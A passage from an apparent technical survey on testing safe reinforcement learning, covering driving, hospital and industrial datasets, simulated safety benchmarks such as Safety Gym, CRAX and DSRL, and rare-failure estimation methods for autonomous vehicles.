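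A large American study called SHRP 2 comes closer to a record of failures. Between 2010 and 2013 it put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers and captured over a thousand crashes, many of them minor, and a larger number of near-crashes. Researchers need a license for the detailed data, and they can view video that identifies drivers only at a secure site. The study has the crashes and near-crashes that most driving logs lack, but its behaviour policy is a mixture of thousands of drivers, and nobody knows how likely any of them was to brake or swerve.

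### Hospital and industrial data

Hospitals have been more willing to share data than driving companies, even though their records are at least as private. MIMIC covers intensive-care patients at one hospital in Boston, and the eICU database covers more than 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals. Both are free on PhysioNet, a research archive. Small samples are open to anyone, but for full access researchers must verify their identity, complete training in research on human subjects, and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. The curators remove names and shift the dates but keep the intervals between events, because almost any analysis depends on the order and timing of treatments.

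These databases contain doses, laboratory results and vital signs over time, as well as many failures, because about one patient in ten died in hospital. They are therefore the main real-world resource for research on reinforcement learning in medicine. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that medical records still cover only a limited part of the possible states and actions. Errors in the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices can also bias the result.

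A patient's death also doesn't provide the safety cost that a reinforcement learning test needs at every step. It comes at the end of a stay, after hundreds of decisions, and many patients would have died under any treatment. Researchers have to define the cost themselves, for example as a penalty for each hour of low blood pressure, so two groups using the same database can test against different definitions of safety.

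Factories and power plants publish fewer control logs, and the public ones show how uncommon real faults are. SWaT contains eleven days of readings from 51 sensors and actuators in a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. Its failures are cyberattacks that researchers staged over the last four days. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras collected examples of undesirable events in offshore wells for the 3W dataset. The first release has 1,025 real examples, of which 597 show normal operation. Only 12 real examples show a rapid loss of productivity, so the developers added 439 simulated ones. Scaling, a build-up of mineral deposits in a valve, has four real examples and ten that experts drew by hand.

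| Data | Actions | Safety costs | Failures | Action probabilities | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo motion data | Inferred from movement | None, but researchers can compute some from distances | Very few | No | Free for non-commercial use |
| Waymo rare scenes | The vehicle's path | Human ratings of possible paths | Very few | No | Free for non-commercial use |
| AD4RL human driving | Derived from recorded traffic | Safety terms are part of the reward | Very few | No | Open |
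| SHRP 2 | Pedals and steering for many cars | Labels for crashes and near-crashes | Over a thousand crashes | No | License, with some data on site only |
| MIMIC and eICU | Doses and other treatments | None, but researchers can define them | Many deaths and complications | No | Training and a signed agreement |
| SWaT | Pump and valve states | Labels for attacks | Staged | No | On request |
| 3W, first release | Few | Labels for events | Few real, many simulated | No | Open |
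| NHTSA crash reports | Categories and text | Severity of injury | Thousands a year | No | Open, with redactions |

Unlike the clothing site's logs, none of these sources records action probabilities. Automated vehicles could store them whenever their software chooses at random among actions. But many controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so their logs contain no information about the alternatives.

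### Operators avoid danger

Even with full access to a company's logs, a tester would find little of what a safety test needs, because the people and machines that produce them are trying to stay out of trouble. In a log of $N$ decisions, the expected number of examples of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$N\,d(s)\,\pi_b(a\mid s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of decisions that arise in state $s$ and $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of choosing $a$ there. Suppose a fleet logs a million decisions, one in 10,000 of them in a dangerous state, and the policy takes a risky action in that state one time in 50. The log will contain about two examples. If the company improves its policy and halves both rates, the expected number falls to one half. Safer operation therefore makes the log less useful for judging a riskier policy.

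The same problem is more worrying in medicine. Doctors treat severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The sickest patients get the most treatment and also do worst, so a learning system can associate aggressive treatment with bad results. Riachi and colleagues describe a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for these patients. The system had no examples of untreated severe sepsis.

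Human supervision hides some failures too. When a test driver takes over from an automated vehicle, the recording shows what the driver did but not whether the vehicle would have crashed on its own. Counting every takeover as a crash overstates the risk, while ignoring takeovers makes the vehicle look safer than it is. An engineer can replay the scene in a simulator to estimate what would have happened, but the answer then depends on the simulator.

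Collections of rare scenes have the opposite bias. Their curators deliberately pick unusual events, which helps developers find weaknesses. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary driving from results on such a set, a tester would need to know how likely each kind of scene was to be included. Knowing that the scenes are rare as a group isn't enough, because one kind may be a hundred times more common than another.

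To calculate a crash rate, a tester needs crash reports and ordinary driving logs from the same policy over the same period. If the crashes come from one company's software in Phoenix and the logs from another's in San Francisco, the resulting rate describes neither fleet. Companies have matching records for their own software but usually keep them private.

Developers also collect crash data by staging accidents with test vehicles, according to Sandhaus and colleagues. A closed track improves coverage because testers can take actions there that would be unacceptable on a public road. But testers still have to choose which accidents to stage, and how often they stage each kind has no connection with how often it happens in traffic.

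### The arguments for secrecy and for sharing

One argument for secrecy is that it protects people outside the company. Street video shows faces and license plates, and a series of locations can reveal where someone lives even after faces are blurred. Drivers who let a company record them may not expect the video to appear in a lawsuit. If disclosure increases liability, a company may also record less, or avoid studying near-misses that a court could later treat as warnings.

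The cost of curation is another good argument against compulsory sharing. A company that pays hundreds of people to find dangerous events in its recordings will be reluctant to do so if competitors get the results free, so compulsory sharing could lead to less safety data overall. This argument applies more to the company's labels, search tools and analysis than to the basic facts of a crash, which happened on a public road and may already be in police records. NHTSA similarly treats nearly all the information on its form as the kind that police reports and crash databases already make public.

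One argument for sharing these records is that the public bears part of the risk. If a company learns that its vehicles fail to recognize a fallen cyclist and withholds that knowledge, another company's vehicle may make the same mistake. Sandhaus and colleagues compare sharing such knowledge to Volvo's decision to let others freely use its patent for the modern seat belt. Aviation is perhaps a better comparison, because competing airlines share incident data through systems that avoid punishing those who report. Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting remains essential to safety oversight.

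Voluntary sharing is unlikely to be enough, because a company that is alone in publishing its failures looks worse than rivals that stay silent. A rule requiring every company to share would remove that disadvantage. It could start with information that reveals little about a company's design, such as the mileage of each software version and a short record of speed, steering and braking before each crash. Companies would object that mileage by version reveals how fast they are developing, and NHTSA has already declined to collect fleet mileage. With those two items, outsiders could calculate a crash rate for a particular policy and see what the vehicle did in the few seconds before each crash, though they still couldn't tell what a different policy would have done.

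## Simulated benchmarks and the datasets made from them

A tester can run a different policy in a simulator thousands of times, without hurting anyone, to see what it would have done. Researchers mostly compare safe reinforcement learning methods on a few shared sets of simulated tasks, in which robots avoid obstacles or walking figures keep to a speed limit.

### Robots among hazards

Many current tests are based on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. Earlier papers used different environments and scoring, so their methods were hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained Markov decision process as a common model and built Safety Gym around it. They expected that some systems, especially those that interact with people, would be too hard to simulate well and would have to learn in the real world.

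Safety Gym has three robots: a point that turns and moves forward or back, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged one called Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Depending on the task, the arena also contains circular hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Every pairing of robot and task has a level without hazards for debugging and two levels with safety costs, and the levels with costs make up 18 environments. The layout changes at random before each run, so a policy can't succeed by memorizing a route.

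The safety cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so a policy counts as safe if, on average, no more than 2.5% of its steps are unsafe. They also reported the average cost per step over all of training, because a system that learns in the real world does harm while it learns. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so training exactly at the limit would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

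A policy can keep its safety cost low by doing very little, so benchmarks need to report reward as well as cost. Ray and colleagues compared standard PPO, a common algorithm that ignores the safety cost, with a Lagrangian version that subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the cost is above the limit. Across the 18 environments, the Lagrangian version cut cost in excess of the limit by 97% but earned only 24% as much reward as standard PPO. With the Doggo robot, it earned essentially no reward, although standard PPO learned to control the robot well.

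Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, keeps the navigation tasks and adds walking and running figures with a speed limit. The limit for its four-legged "ant" is 2.62 meters per second, and each step above it adds a cost of 1. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used safety benchmark for continuous control, in which actions are quantities such as motor forces.

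CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues, is a faster alternative to Safety-Gymnasium. It runs simulation and training on a graphics processor, with thousands of copies of a task in parallel. On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on one task and about a million on two others. The full evaluation of eight algorithms took two weeks on one processor with CRAX, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

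CRAX has eight kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. Its safety costs are more varied than those of Safety Gym.

| CRAX task | Safety cost at each step |
|---|---|
| Reach goals, or push a block to them | Rises from zero at the edge of a round hazard zone to a maximum at its center; fixed cost for touching a solid obstacle |
| Circle a fixed point | Cost for entering a hazard; fixed cost for leaving the permitted area |
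| Run under a speed limit | Fixed cost above the limit |
| Walk under a low ceiling | Rises with height above the ceiling |
| Walk along a path | Rises with the square of how far a foot steps into a hazard; fixed cost for falling |
| Walk with some feet raised | Fixed cost for each restricted foot on the floor |
| Reach a target with an arm | Fixed cost for each hazard the arm crosses |

These choices can decide which policies count as safe. Suppose a robot spends 40 steps of a run halfway between the edge and the center of a round hazard zone. Under Safety Gym's rule, the run has a total cost of 40, which is above the limit of 25. Under CRAX's rule, with a maximum of 1 per step, the same run has a total cost of 20, which is below the limit. The simulation produces no injury or damage that could show which rule is better.

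How much performance an agent gives up for safety also depends on the layout. In one CRAX run, PPO reached 33 goals by driving straight through the hazards, while a constrained algorithm went around most of them and still reached 31. On the easiest level of the low-ceiling and path tasks, even PPO ended within the cost limit, so testers can use that level to compare how well algorithms walk but learn very little about how they handle a constraint.

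### DSRL

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX are mainly for systems that learn by acting. Offline reinforcement learning needs a fixed dataset, and the usual collection for it, D4RL, has rewards but no safety costs. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides both in DSRL, a collection of 75,207 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators.

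| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | Longest run, in steps | Cost limits in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40 and 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, with balls, cars, drones and ants | 8 | 14,498 | 100 to 500 | 10, 20 and 40 |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10, 20 and 40 |

To get a wide range of behavior, Liu and colleagues trained agents with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They kept the agents' actions fairly random throughout so that the agents would keep exploring. For the driving tasks, according to the appendix, the behavior comes instead from cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers behave in traffic, with settings that make them more or less aggressive. The safety cost in these tasks comes from collisions,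 leaving the road and speeding.

For every step, each file records the observation, action, reward, cost and next observation, and whether the run ended or reached its time limit. It doesn't record the probability of each action, so researchers who want to reweight the data have to estimate those probabilities, as they do with hospital records.

Liu and colleagues then thinned the data by plotting each trajectory by its total reward and total cost and removing trajectories from crowded regions of the plot. This keeps the trajectories varied but changes how common dangerous ones appear to be. If an agent produces 900 trajectories with a cost of 10 and 100 with a cost of 200, and the filter keeps 50 of each, the average cost rises from 29 to 105. DSRL is therefore suitable for training a policy but not for estimating how often the agents that produced its data failed.

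The software includes three more filters, which let researchers make a dataset harder in a controlled way.

- **Density.** This filter keeps only a fraction of the trajectories. With more data, most algorithms had lower costs.
- **Discarding.** This filter removes trajectories within a chosen range of reward and cost. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the high-reward runs from the low-cost half of the data, so that only dangerous runs earned a lot. They called the result a "tempting" dataset, and algorithms trained on it usually earned high rewards at high cost in the Bullet tasks. Removing the high-reward runs from the high-cost half tended to make the policies safer.
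- **Noise.** This filter relabels up to 10% of the high-cost runs as if they had earned high rewards at low cost, to imitate lucky or faulty records. One algorithm, CPQ, lost a lot of reward and became much more dangerous in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

Neither of the experiments that discard data imitates a cautious operator's log, which would contain hardly any high-cost runs. A researcher could test this case with the existing software, because its filter can remove those runs.

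### How DSRL scores a policy

The cost limits differ between tests, so DSRL reports a normalized cost. If a policy's average total cost per run is $C_\pi$ and the cost limit is $d$, then

$$\text{normalized cost}=\frac{C_\pi}{d},$$

and a score below 1 counts as safe. When the limit is zero, a small constant added to both numbers avoids division by zero. Reward has its own scale, $(R_\pi-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. A policy that earns 300 on a task with a range of 100 to 500 scores 0.5.

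Liu and colleagues test each algorithm under three limits and average the results. In this invented example, an algorithm produces one policy for each limit.

| Cost limit | Average cost per run | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.5 |

The mean is 0.93, so the algorithm counts as safe on this task, even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. The score for that limit alone is more useful to a user who must meet it.

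Each published score averages 180 runs, with 20 for each combination of three limits and three random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of training). Results vary widely between runs. In one Bullet task, the results table marks an algorithm as safe with a normalized cost of 0.96, but the standard deviation is 2.67. Even if all 180 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.2, so the true average could easily be above the safety threshold of 1.

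### What the baseline algorithms achieved

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods. Two only imitate the data, BC-All by copying every trajectory and BC-Safe by copying only those that meet the cost limit. CDT, a sequence model similar in design to a language model, predicts actions to match a requested reward and cost. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ use Q-learning, which chooses actions by predicting the total future reward and cost of each. COptiDICE estimates how the new policy's mix of states and actions should differ from the mix in the data.

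Each cell gives the average normalized reward, then the average normalized cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
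| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-Safe, one of the simplest methods, is the only one with an average cost below the limit in all three simulators, but at a large loss of reward. CDT earns more reward, but its average cost is slightly above the limit in two of the three. Liu and colleagues still describe it as generally combining higher rewards with safety.

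The Q-learning methods exceed the cost limit in some tasks and are too cautious to earn much reward in others. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit in one button-pressing task. In the driving tasks it had almost no cost, but its average reward was below the lowest in the records. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted cost. If the limit is 20 and the algorithm predicts a cost of 18 for a policy whose true cost is 25, it applies little or no penalty. If it predicts 24 when the true cost is 15, it penalizes a safe policy. An error of the same size in the predicted reward usually matters much less because the reward isn't compared with a threshold.

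The gap between BC-All and BC-Safe comes from how DSRL was made. Half or more of its trajectories may break a strict limit, so copying all of them is dangerous. In a log from a careful hospital or driving company, nearly every trajectory would be safe, and the two methods would learn almost the same policy. BC-Safe also needs enough safe trajectories that perform the task reasonably well.

### Whether the rankings hold on another benchmark

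If benchmarks are a useful guide to choosing an algorithm, the best algorithms on one should also do well on others. Results from these suites are mixed.

Results on Safety Gym reversed an earlier ranking of two approaches. In 2017 Achiam and other colleagues had introduced constrained policy optimisation, which calculates a new penalty for the cost at each training update, and found that it enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. On Safety Gym, constrained policy optimisation exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it. Ray and colleagues concluded that the new environments were harder. But they had left out a component of the 2017 version, a learned predictor of failures, so the harder environments may not explain the whole reversal.

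The DSRL results allow a closer comparison, since the same code ran in all three simulators. BEAR-Lag has the highest average cost of the seven methods in the Bullet tasks and the second lowest in MetaDrive. COptiDICE has the third lowest in Safety-Gymnasium and the highest in MetaDrive. BC-Safe and CDT are more consistent. They have the two lowest average costs in both Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet, and their average costs in MetaDrive are below the limit.

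Nearly identical tasks can give different results. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet both have a task in which a car drives in a circle without leaving a permitted area. In the Bullet version, CPQ scored 0.71 for reward and 0.33 for cost, one of the best results for that task. In the easier of the two Safety-Gymnasium versions, it scored 0.02 for reward and 2.29 for cost, and none of the seven methods met the cost limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Safety-Gymnasium runs have more steps, each covering less time. If so, changing how often the policy makes a decision could change which algorithms look safe.

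Tomilin and colleagues found no overall winner on CRAX either. Across 24 combinations of task and level, they counted how often each algorithm earned the highest reward among those that met the cost limit. The algorithm P3O came first eight times and FOCOPS six times. FOCOPS did best at navigation and at reaching with an arm, but worst at several walking tasks. The Lagrangian version of PPO met the limit in 96% of cases, more than any other algorithm, but came first only twice.

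Tuning can also change how the algorithms rank. In the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1, which limits how far the policy may change in one update. The rewards of three safe algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and the algorithms overtook FOCOPS. That setting has nothing to do with safety, so researchers who tune their own method more carefully than its rivals could report the gain from tuning as an improvement in safe learning.

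Benchmark scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Tomilin and colleagues trained on the easiest level with up to 20 seeds. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score, and the ranking of the algorithms was unclear. With five, it extended about 22%. In two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Both Safety Gym and DSRL used three seeds, so small differences in their tables deserve little weight.

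### What these tests can and cannot measure

The features that make these tests convenient also make them unlike problems in medicine or driving. Anyone can run the same task with the same code, and a tester who doubts a policy's measured cost can run the policy another thousand times. But the harm in these tasks is common and mild. In Safety Gym, a run's cost cannot exceed 1,000, which is only 40 times the limit of 25. By the extended rule of three, 120 runs with no cost would show with 95% confidence that a policy meets the limit. At the speeds Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, those runs would take less than a minute.

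These suites contain no disasters, so they can't expose a policy that causes rare ones. The worst event in a single step is usually touching an object or crossing a line. Good scores therefore show that an algorithm can trade reward against frequent minor violations. This is useful for real constraints of the same kind, such as limits on motor wear or on time spent slightly above a target temperature, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm can prevent deaths.

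The data have the same problem. In one of DSRL's circling tasks, the most dangerous trajectory has a total cost of about 400 over a run of at most 500 steps, so the car broke the rule for most of the run. Few operators of real equipment would let that continue, let alone record it repeatedly. Offline algorithms that learn from DSRL are trained on many kinds of failure, so their success may depend on examples that a real log would lack.

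Testing on DSRL is not fully offline. The algorithms train on fixed data, but Liu and colleagues chose their settings by running the resulting policies in the simulator and keeping the settings that performed best. They did this to show the most that each method could achieve, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't settled how to choose settings from logged data alone. Scoring seven methods on 38 tasks then took another 47,880 simulator runs. If each run were one night of insulin dosing for a patient, thousands of people would be exposed to policies not yet known to be safe.

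### Attempts at realism

Some benchmarks, such as the Real-World RL suite, try to bring simulated tests closer to real operating conditions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built this software from their list of challenges. It can delay actions, observations or rewards, add noise, freeze a sensor at its last value, or replace a reading with a default. It can also change the simulated machine between runs, for example by making the pole on a cart anything from 0.3 to 3 times its normal length. In one setting, a property drifts steadily and then returns to its starting value, as if a part had worn out and been replaced.

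Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms on four of these tasks. Delaying actions or observations by up to 20 steps reduced performance, while delaying rewards generally had little effect until the delay reached about 100 steps. Frozen and missing sensor readings also reduced performance considerably. Policies trained on an unchanged machine often failed completely after the researchers altered it. Even mild faults made the algorithms fail quickly when several occurred at once.

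The suite also has safety constraints that a policy either meets or breaks at each step. The cart, for instance, must stay within part of its track, keep its acceleration below a limit, and avoid swinging the pole fast when it is nearly upright. In the main experiment on constraints, the algorithms were not given these constraints, and the software only counted violations. Within a run, violations were more frequent as the cart swung back and forth. In another experiment, the researchers added the number of satisfied constraints to the reward. A larger weight on safety soon reduced violations, but too large a weight ruined performance on the task itself.

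These tests are good at exposing fragile algorithms. A developer who knows that a real pump responds two seconds late can add that delay to the simulation and see how the algorithm copes. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose the size of many changes by finding out which sizes would affect learning, so the results don't show how common or severe such faults are in practice.

In 2021, Rong-Jun Qin and colleagues introduced NeoRL, a benchmark with more realistic data. Its datasets are fairly small and come from policies that explore little, as is usual for logs of real systems. It also includes separate test data so that researchers can check a policy before deployment, as a company would have to. Many algorithms had trouble beating a deterministic version of the behaviour policy, and the checks on logged data did little to help researchers choose between policies.

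Its 2025 successor, NeoRL-2, adds delayed effects, outside influences that the policy can't control, and safety constraints. It has seven datasets, including one for blood glucose control. Again, current methods often failed to do better than the policy that produced the data. This is less encouraging than most DSRL results, and probably closer to what an operator with a small log of cautious behavior should expect. But all seven datasets come from simulated tasks, so they contain only the kinds of failure the simulators can produce.

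## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A driving simulator can include the serious crashes that benchmark tasks leave out. But if its traffic is realistic, those crashes are as rare in the simulator as on the road, and estimating a one-in-a-million crash rate to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. Testers therefore make the simulated traffic more dangerous so that failures happen often, and correct the results for that change.

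### Making failures common

Suppose a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million, and a tester changes the other drivers' behavior so that the car crashes on one trip in 100. Crashes are now 10,000 times too common, so each one gets an importance weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 trips the tester can expect about 100 crashes, which together count as 0.01 of a crash after weighting. Dividing by the 10,000 trips gives the original rate of one in a million.

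A constant weight shrinks the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the relative error depends only on the new crash rate. Putting 0.01 into the direct-sampling formula gives

$$n=\frac{1-0.01}{0.01\times 0.1^{2}}=9{,}900$$

trips for a relative error of 10%, instead of about 100 million.

Real tests save less than this because the weights vary, and a badly chosen change can mislead the tester. Suppose half of the crashes come from cut-ins and half from drivers who run red lights, and the tester makes only the cut-in crashes common. A test of 10,000 trips then has a 99.5% chance of containing no red-light crash, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single red-light crash with a weight of about 1 raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate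 only over many such tests.

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) describes the ideal sampling distribution as the original distribution restricted to runs that fail. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so one run would be enough to find that rate. But building this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, so testers approximate the distribution. In the cross-entropy method, they sample simulator runs from an adjustable distribution, shift it toward the runs that came closest to failure, and repeat.

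Sarkar and Czarnecki tested an alternative on cut-ins, using recorded driving from Michigan. Their method searches among eight driving styles, such as cutting in fast and close, for the one most likely to cause trouble. They report that it was about 10,000 times faster than direct sampling and 33% faster than the cross-entropy method. Testers also learn which driving style is dangerous. But their cut-in has only two variables, the other car's speed and the gap it leaves, while a whole trip has thousands.

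Another technique, splitting, doesn't require weights. To find out how often an insulin policy lets a patient's glucose fall below 40 mg/dL, a tester could set thresholds at 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. The simulator runs many nights, saves those in which glucose falls below 90, restarts copies from that moment with fresh random variation, and repeats the process at each later threshold. If one run in ten reaches the next threshold at each of the six stages, the probability of a severe low is one in a million. About 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,000 in all, would estimate that probability to within 10%, assuming the runs are independent and every run at a threshold is equally likely to reach the next.

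Splitting works best when danger builds gradually. If a faulty pump suddenly delivers a day's insulin, earlier glucose readings give no warning, so splitting does not make the fault occur more often in simulation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Developers often need to know how a system fails before they consider how often it fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a method in which a second learner searches for the most likely path to failure. This learner controls the random parts of the simulation, such as sensor errors and other people's movements, while the system under test runs unchanged.

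At each step, the learner's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable failing run. For example, a crash that needs three disturbances with a probability of 1/10 each gives a higher total reward than one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1/100,000.

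Lee applied the method to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft to search for the most likely near-collisions in mid-air. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works. A second version searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't, which could help a developer check whether a software update has introduced new faults. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than the earlier search technique, with less effort.

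The most likely failure isn't always a useful one to find. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes no driver could avoid and to keep finding the same kinds. For example, a pedestrian who steps out two meters in front of a moving car will be hit whatever the software does. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a more varied set of failures.

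The probability of the most likely failure path can also be far lower than the failure rate, which includes every path to failure. If that path has a probability of one in a billion and 999 others are about as likely, the system fails about once in a million runs, and the learner has found only a thousandth of the risk.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to be dangerous at the right moments so that they could estimate the overall risk over longer drives. They started with a traffic model based on recordings from two driving programs at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each background vehicle a probability for each of 33 maneuvers: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to the left or right.

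If the testers changed every vehicle's behavior at every step, the weight of a trip would be the product of thousands of ratios, and a few trips would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore change only the vehicle that poses the greatest danger, and only at critical moments. All other behavior follows the traffic model, so its ratio is 1. For example, if the model gives a cut-in a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the testers raise it to 1 in 10, the trip's weight falls by a factor of 1,000 when the vehicle cuts in and rises by about 11% when it doesn't.

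A neural network learns how far to raise these probabilities. Only crashes affect its reward, and the penalty for each crash grows with the crash's weight. The network therefore learns to make the more likely crashes common enough that no single crash dominates the estimate.

Feng and colleagues call their method "dense" because it discards from the training data the steps in which nothing the background vehicles do would noticeably change the risk of a crash. This is a practical way to address the curse of rarity. In a separate experiment, they trained two otherwise identical networks to cause as many crashes as possible. For one network, they discarded the uncritical steps, which made up 99.3% of the data. That network learned the task, while the one trained on all the data made no progress.

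Feng and colleagues also found that the network underestimated the crash rate when it collected its own training data, because a network that never tries a dangerous maneuver collects no data on the crashes that maneuver would cause. They solved this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that attempts the dangerous maneuver 1% of the time.

The table shows how many runs each approach needs for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate.

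| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 meters of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

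The first result is the best supported, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million trips in ordinary simulated traffic. The crash rate there agreed with the weighted estimate from the trained traffic, within the precision of the test. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million trips in ordinary traffic and, before weighting, once in 310 in the trained traffic. With equal weights, the test would have needed about 9,300 trips at that higher rate, but the uneven weights made it roughly ten times longer.

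The speed-up reported for the test tracks is larger but has no such check, because driving 25 million real laps is infeasible. A real car drove on an empty track while a computer sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. The steering, braking and delays were real, but the car didn't have to detect the other vehicles with its own sensors. Feng and colleagues also used a simpler traffic model on the tracks, because the full one would have required about 10,000 laps. This made the problem easier, which accounts for part of the larger speed-up.

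### Testing a complete driving system

The same group has since built a more varied simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which adds construction zones, cyclists who swerve and pedestrians who step into the road, each with its own probability. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses TeraSim to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a virtual copy of the university's urban test track.

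After about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is about 3.00 per million miles. This is strong evidence that Autoware.Universe is unsafe, but it is a weak test of the acceleration method because about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have produced 100 crashes. The method is most valuable for a car about as safe as a human driver, which would need more than 30 million miles to produce that many.

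The test also found faults that nobody had programmed it to look for. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In other runs, the car had the right of way and didn't slow for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path.

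### A list of failures and a failure rate

A list of failures can be useful without their probabilities. A developer can reproduce the roundabout fault, for example, then repair it and run the case again. Even a badly calibrated simulator is useful for this, as long as the situation could happen on a real road.

Finding failures is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware.Universe a kind of driving test covering 14 skills, and it passed six. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed outside a crosswalk. The testers, like the curators of rare driving scenes, deliberately chose more of the dangerous cases, so the system wouldn't necessarily hit 79% of such pedestrians in ordinary driving.

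*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) likewise separates searching for individual failures from estimating their probability. It proposes an estimator with error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs, whereas a standard error is reliable only in large samples. These bounds account for sampling error but hold only if the simulator's probabilities are correct.

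Some systems avoid this difficulty because the randomness comes from the systems themselves. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study rare events caused by random variation in an agent's own actions. They alter the agent's model to make those events common, then weight the results to correct for the change. Software can calculate how likely the original model was to take each action, so nobody has to estimate those probabilities from recordings. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared the results with independent estimates of each probability. A car's crash rate also depends on what other drivers do, and software cannot calculate the probabilities of their actions directly.

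*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes evaluating safety without those probabilities. It compares vehicles by the size of the set of situations that are dangerous for each one, and argues that for highly automated vehicles this gives approximately the same comparison as crash rates. That could help a buyer choose between two cars, but a regulator checking a car against a fixed safety limit still needs the crash rate.

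### When the traffic model is wrong

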